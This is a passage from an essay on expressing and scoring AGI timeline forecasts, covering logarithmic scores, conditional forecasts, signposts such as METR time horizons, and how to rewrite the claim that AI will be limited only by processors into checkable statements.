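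A forecast also loses points for being broader than necessary. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within a century, and two people forecast the year. One gives each year 1%. The other puts 90% on the first ten years, at 9% each, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other ninety. The concentrated forecast gives the right year nine times as much probability as the even one if AGI arrives in the first decade, and one-ninth as much if it arrives later. The concentrated forecast therefore scores better on average if the true chance of AGI in the first decade is above 50%. If that chance is 80%, the even forecast scores about 1.3 points worse on average.

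Kokotajlo's distribution can be tested in the same way. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms. If those probabilities are right, Kokotajlo's forecast would score −1.33 on average. Someone who acted as if AGI would come in the most likely term, giving it 85% and each of the other periods 5%, would average −2.00. Giving each of the four periods 25% would average −1.39, almost as good as Kokotajlo's own forecast.

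Ord imagines a policymaker who studies this distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea" when AGI will arrive. That is nearly right if the question is which of these four periods it will arrive in. But the forecast is more informative than the policymaker concludes, because it gives only 24% to the last period, which has no end. Someone who had no idea would have little reason to make that probability so low.

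### "Never" and the other conditions

A forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive should include that possibility in the percentiles. If the chance of never is 20%, "an even chance by 2040, if it ever happens" means an overall chance of 40% by 2040 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The overall median is then the year by which the "if it ever happens" distribution reaches 62.5%, which could be decades after 2040. Ord's interval leaves a 10% chance that AGI takes more than 100 years, but it doesn't separate "in the 22nd century" from "never". That distinction hardly matters to a government planning its next budget, but it is essential to a claim about AI's limits.

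Assumptions about politics can matter just as much. The AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some team members had assumed they didn't. The project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible".

Anyone who wants a forecast of what will actually happen has to add the other case. Suppose AGI by 2032 has a 60% chance if nobody slows it down and a 20% chance if governments do, and there is a 30% chance that they will. The overall chance is

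0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

and a newspaper that printed 60% without the condition would be 12 points too high.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason. Officials who are told that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether they could change it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to say how the dates would differ under different investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements. In the example above, the chance of AGI by 2032 is 40 points lower with a slowdown, but the effect of the slowdown itself might be different. Governments are probably more likely to act when AI is improving alarmingly fast, and in that case the comparison would understate the effect of their action. Forecasters should say whether they mean "if we learn that governments have acted" or "if we make them act".

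A forecast can also depend on the unstated condition that its model is right. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures team forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team's model gave him a 70% chance that this would happen by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these probabilities were too confident, partly because of factors nobody had thought of, and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

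Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of setting the model's requirements gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three himself and the team concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### Evidence that would change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to name developments that would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. They think either would mean revising the assumptions behind late dates for AGI.

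A forecaster can say in advance how large the revision would be. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a 30% chance. They think AI has a 70% chance of completing multiweek projects by the end of 2027 if AGI will arrive by 2032, and a 30% chance if it won't. If AI passes the test, the credence becomes

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 50%

and if AI fails, it falls to about 16%. Both examples in the RAND report point towards earlier dates. A forecaster who lists only those has left out half of the calculation, because if success would raise the forecast, failure has to lower it.

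The test needs a precise definition. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a rule of thumb that METR uses for tasks on which AI succeeds half the time. AI always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two weeks would therefore fail many two-week projects however often it tried. Wiblin also notes that METR times people who are new to the software, and that someone familiar with it might take as little as a tenth of the time, so a task that takes a newcomer 80 hours could take an employee one day.

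Some revisions are harder to plan. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. Part of the shift came from data, as new models stayed on METR's fast trend and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the automated coder about six months closer. He could have said beforehand what doubling time would change his forecast, but it's hard to specify how impressive a new model would have to be.

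For similar reasons, Sarma and colleagues warn against letting their indicators automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They suggest using the indicators to organize regular reviews, and matching each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up the programmes beforehand. If big changes come in the late 2020s, yearly reviews will be too slow.

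### Objections to wide ranges

A minister who hears that experts find both 2028 and 2060 credible shouldn't just pick 2060 and do nothing. Ord gives the example of a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't assume it won't erupt just because that is also credible. In the interview, Ord adds that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them. Governments also can't wait for the experts to agree, because he expects the uncertainty to last until just before the events.

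This is a good reply to the minister, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues point out that a small chance of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution, and that rushed regulation does harm that is hard to see, such as deterring research before it starts. A forecast with percentiles at least lets people weigh that harm against a stated risk.

Another objection is that early dates deserve more effort than their probability suggests. If AGI comes soon, few people will have prepared for it, so an extra hour of work might achieve more. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and an hour spent preparing for that case is five times as valuable as an hour spent preparing for a later arrival. The expected value of an hour is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the early case and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one, so preparing for the early case is worth more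 even though it's a quarter as likely. But someone who works on the early case and therefore starts to say "AGI will probably come within five years" is confusing its importance with its probability, which is still 20%.

Ord agrees that governments should do more about the chance of early AGI, but he worries that people who specialize in AI risk may have gone further and bet on it. By his forecast, a project that takes five years to produce results has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, which reduces its expected value by about 20%. If it would achieve ten times as much as a quick project when finished in time, it's still much better. He wants the members of a community to cover all the plausible dates between them, with each person choosing the work that suits them.

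The most practical complaint is that most listeners want one number. Ord says the best short answer is "We don't know". That is honest, but nobody can score it, and listeners can't tell his view from that of someone who has never thought about the question. His forecast fits in one sentence: a one-in-five chance of AGI within five years, an even chance by 2038, and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century. If there is room for only one number, a probability by a date that matters to the listener, such as "one in five by 2031", is better than a year, such as "2038", because it is much harder to mistake for a promise.

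### The claim about processors, rewritten

The claim "AI will be limited only by processors" has no date, measure of ability or probability, but each of its three versions can be turned into a checkable statement. The first two use a list of 20 kinds of cognitive work that the forecaster publishes now. They are tested with new tasks of these kinds, graded by judges who don't know whose work they are seeing.

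| Version | Checkable statement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Before the end of 2050, AI will beat the best human specialists in at least 11 of the 20 kinds of work. | 75% |
| Middle | Before the end of 2040, if a developer trains four models by one fixed method, each with ten times the compute of the last, scores in at least 10 of the 20 kinds will rise at every step, and the largest model will beat the best specialists there in nine comparisons out of ten. | 40% |
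| Strong | If a developer gives an AI system 1,000 times its usual compute, but no new data, methods or measurements, it will predict whether each of 20 drugs will succeed in a five-year trial, with at most one mistake. | 1% |

The confidence figures are judgments. All three are lower than the credences for the original statements (96%, 73% and 2%) because the rewritten ones add deadlines or thresholds. If AI fell short in 2050, that wouldn't prove biology sets a barrier, since developers might still be missing a method.

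The experiment for the middle version takes a lot of compute but is feasible. The three smaller models would add only about 11% to the compute needed for the largest one.

No experiment could prove the strong version, and a defender could blame a failure on too little compute. But anyone confident that only processors matter should give the drug predictions a much higher chance than 1%. If they say 90% and the system makes two mistakes, their logarithmic score will be −2.30, compared with −0.01 for someone who said 1%.
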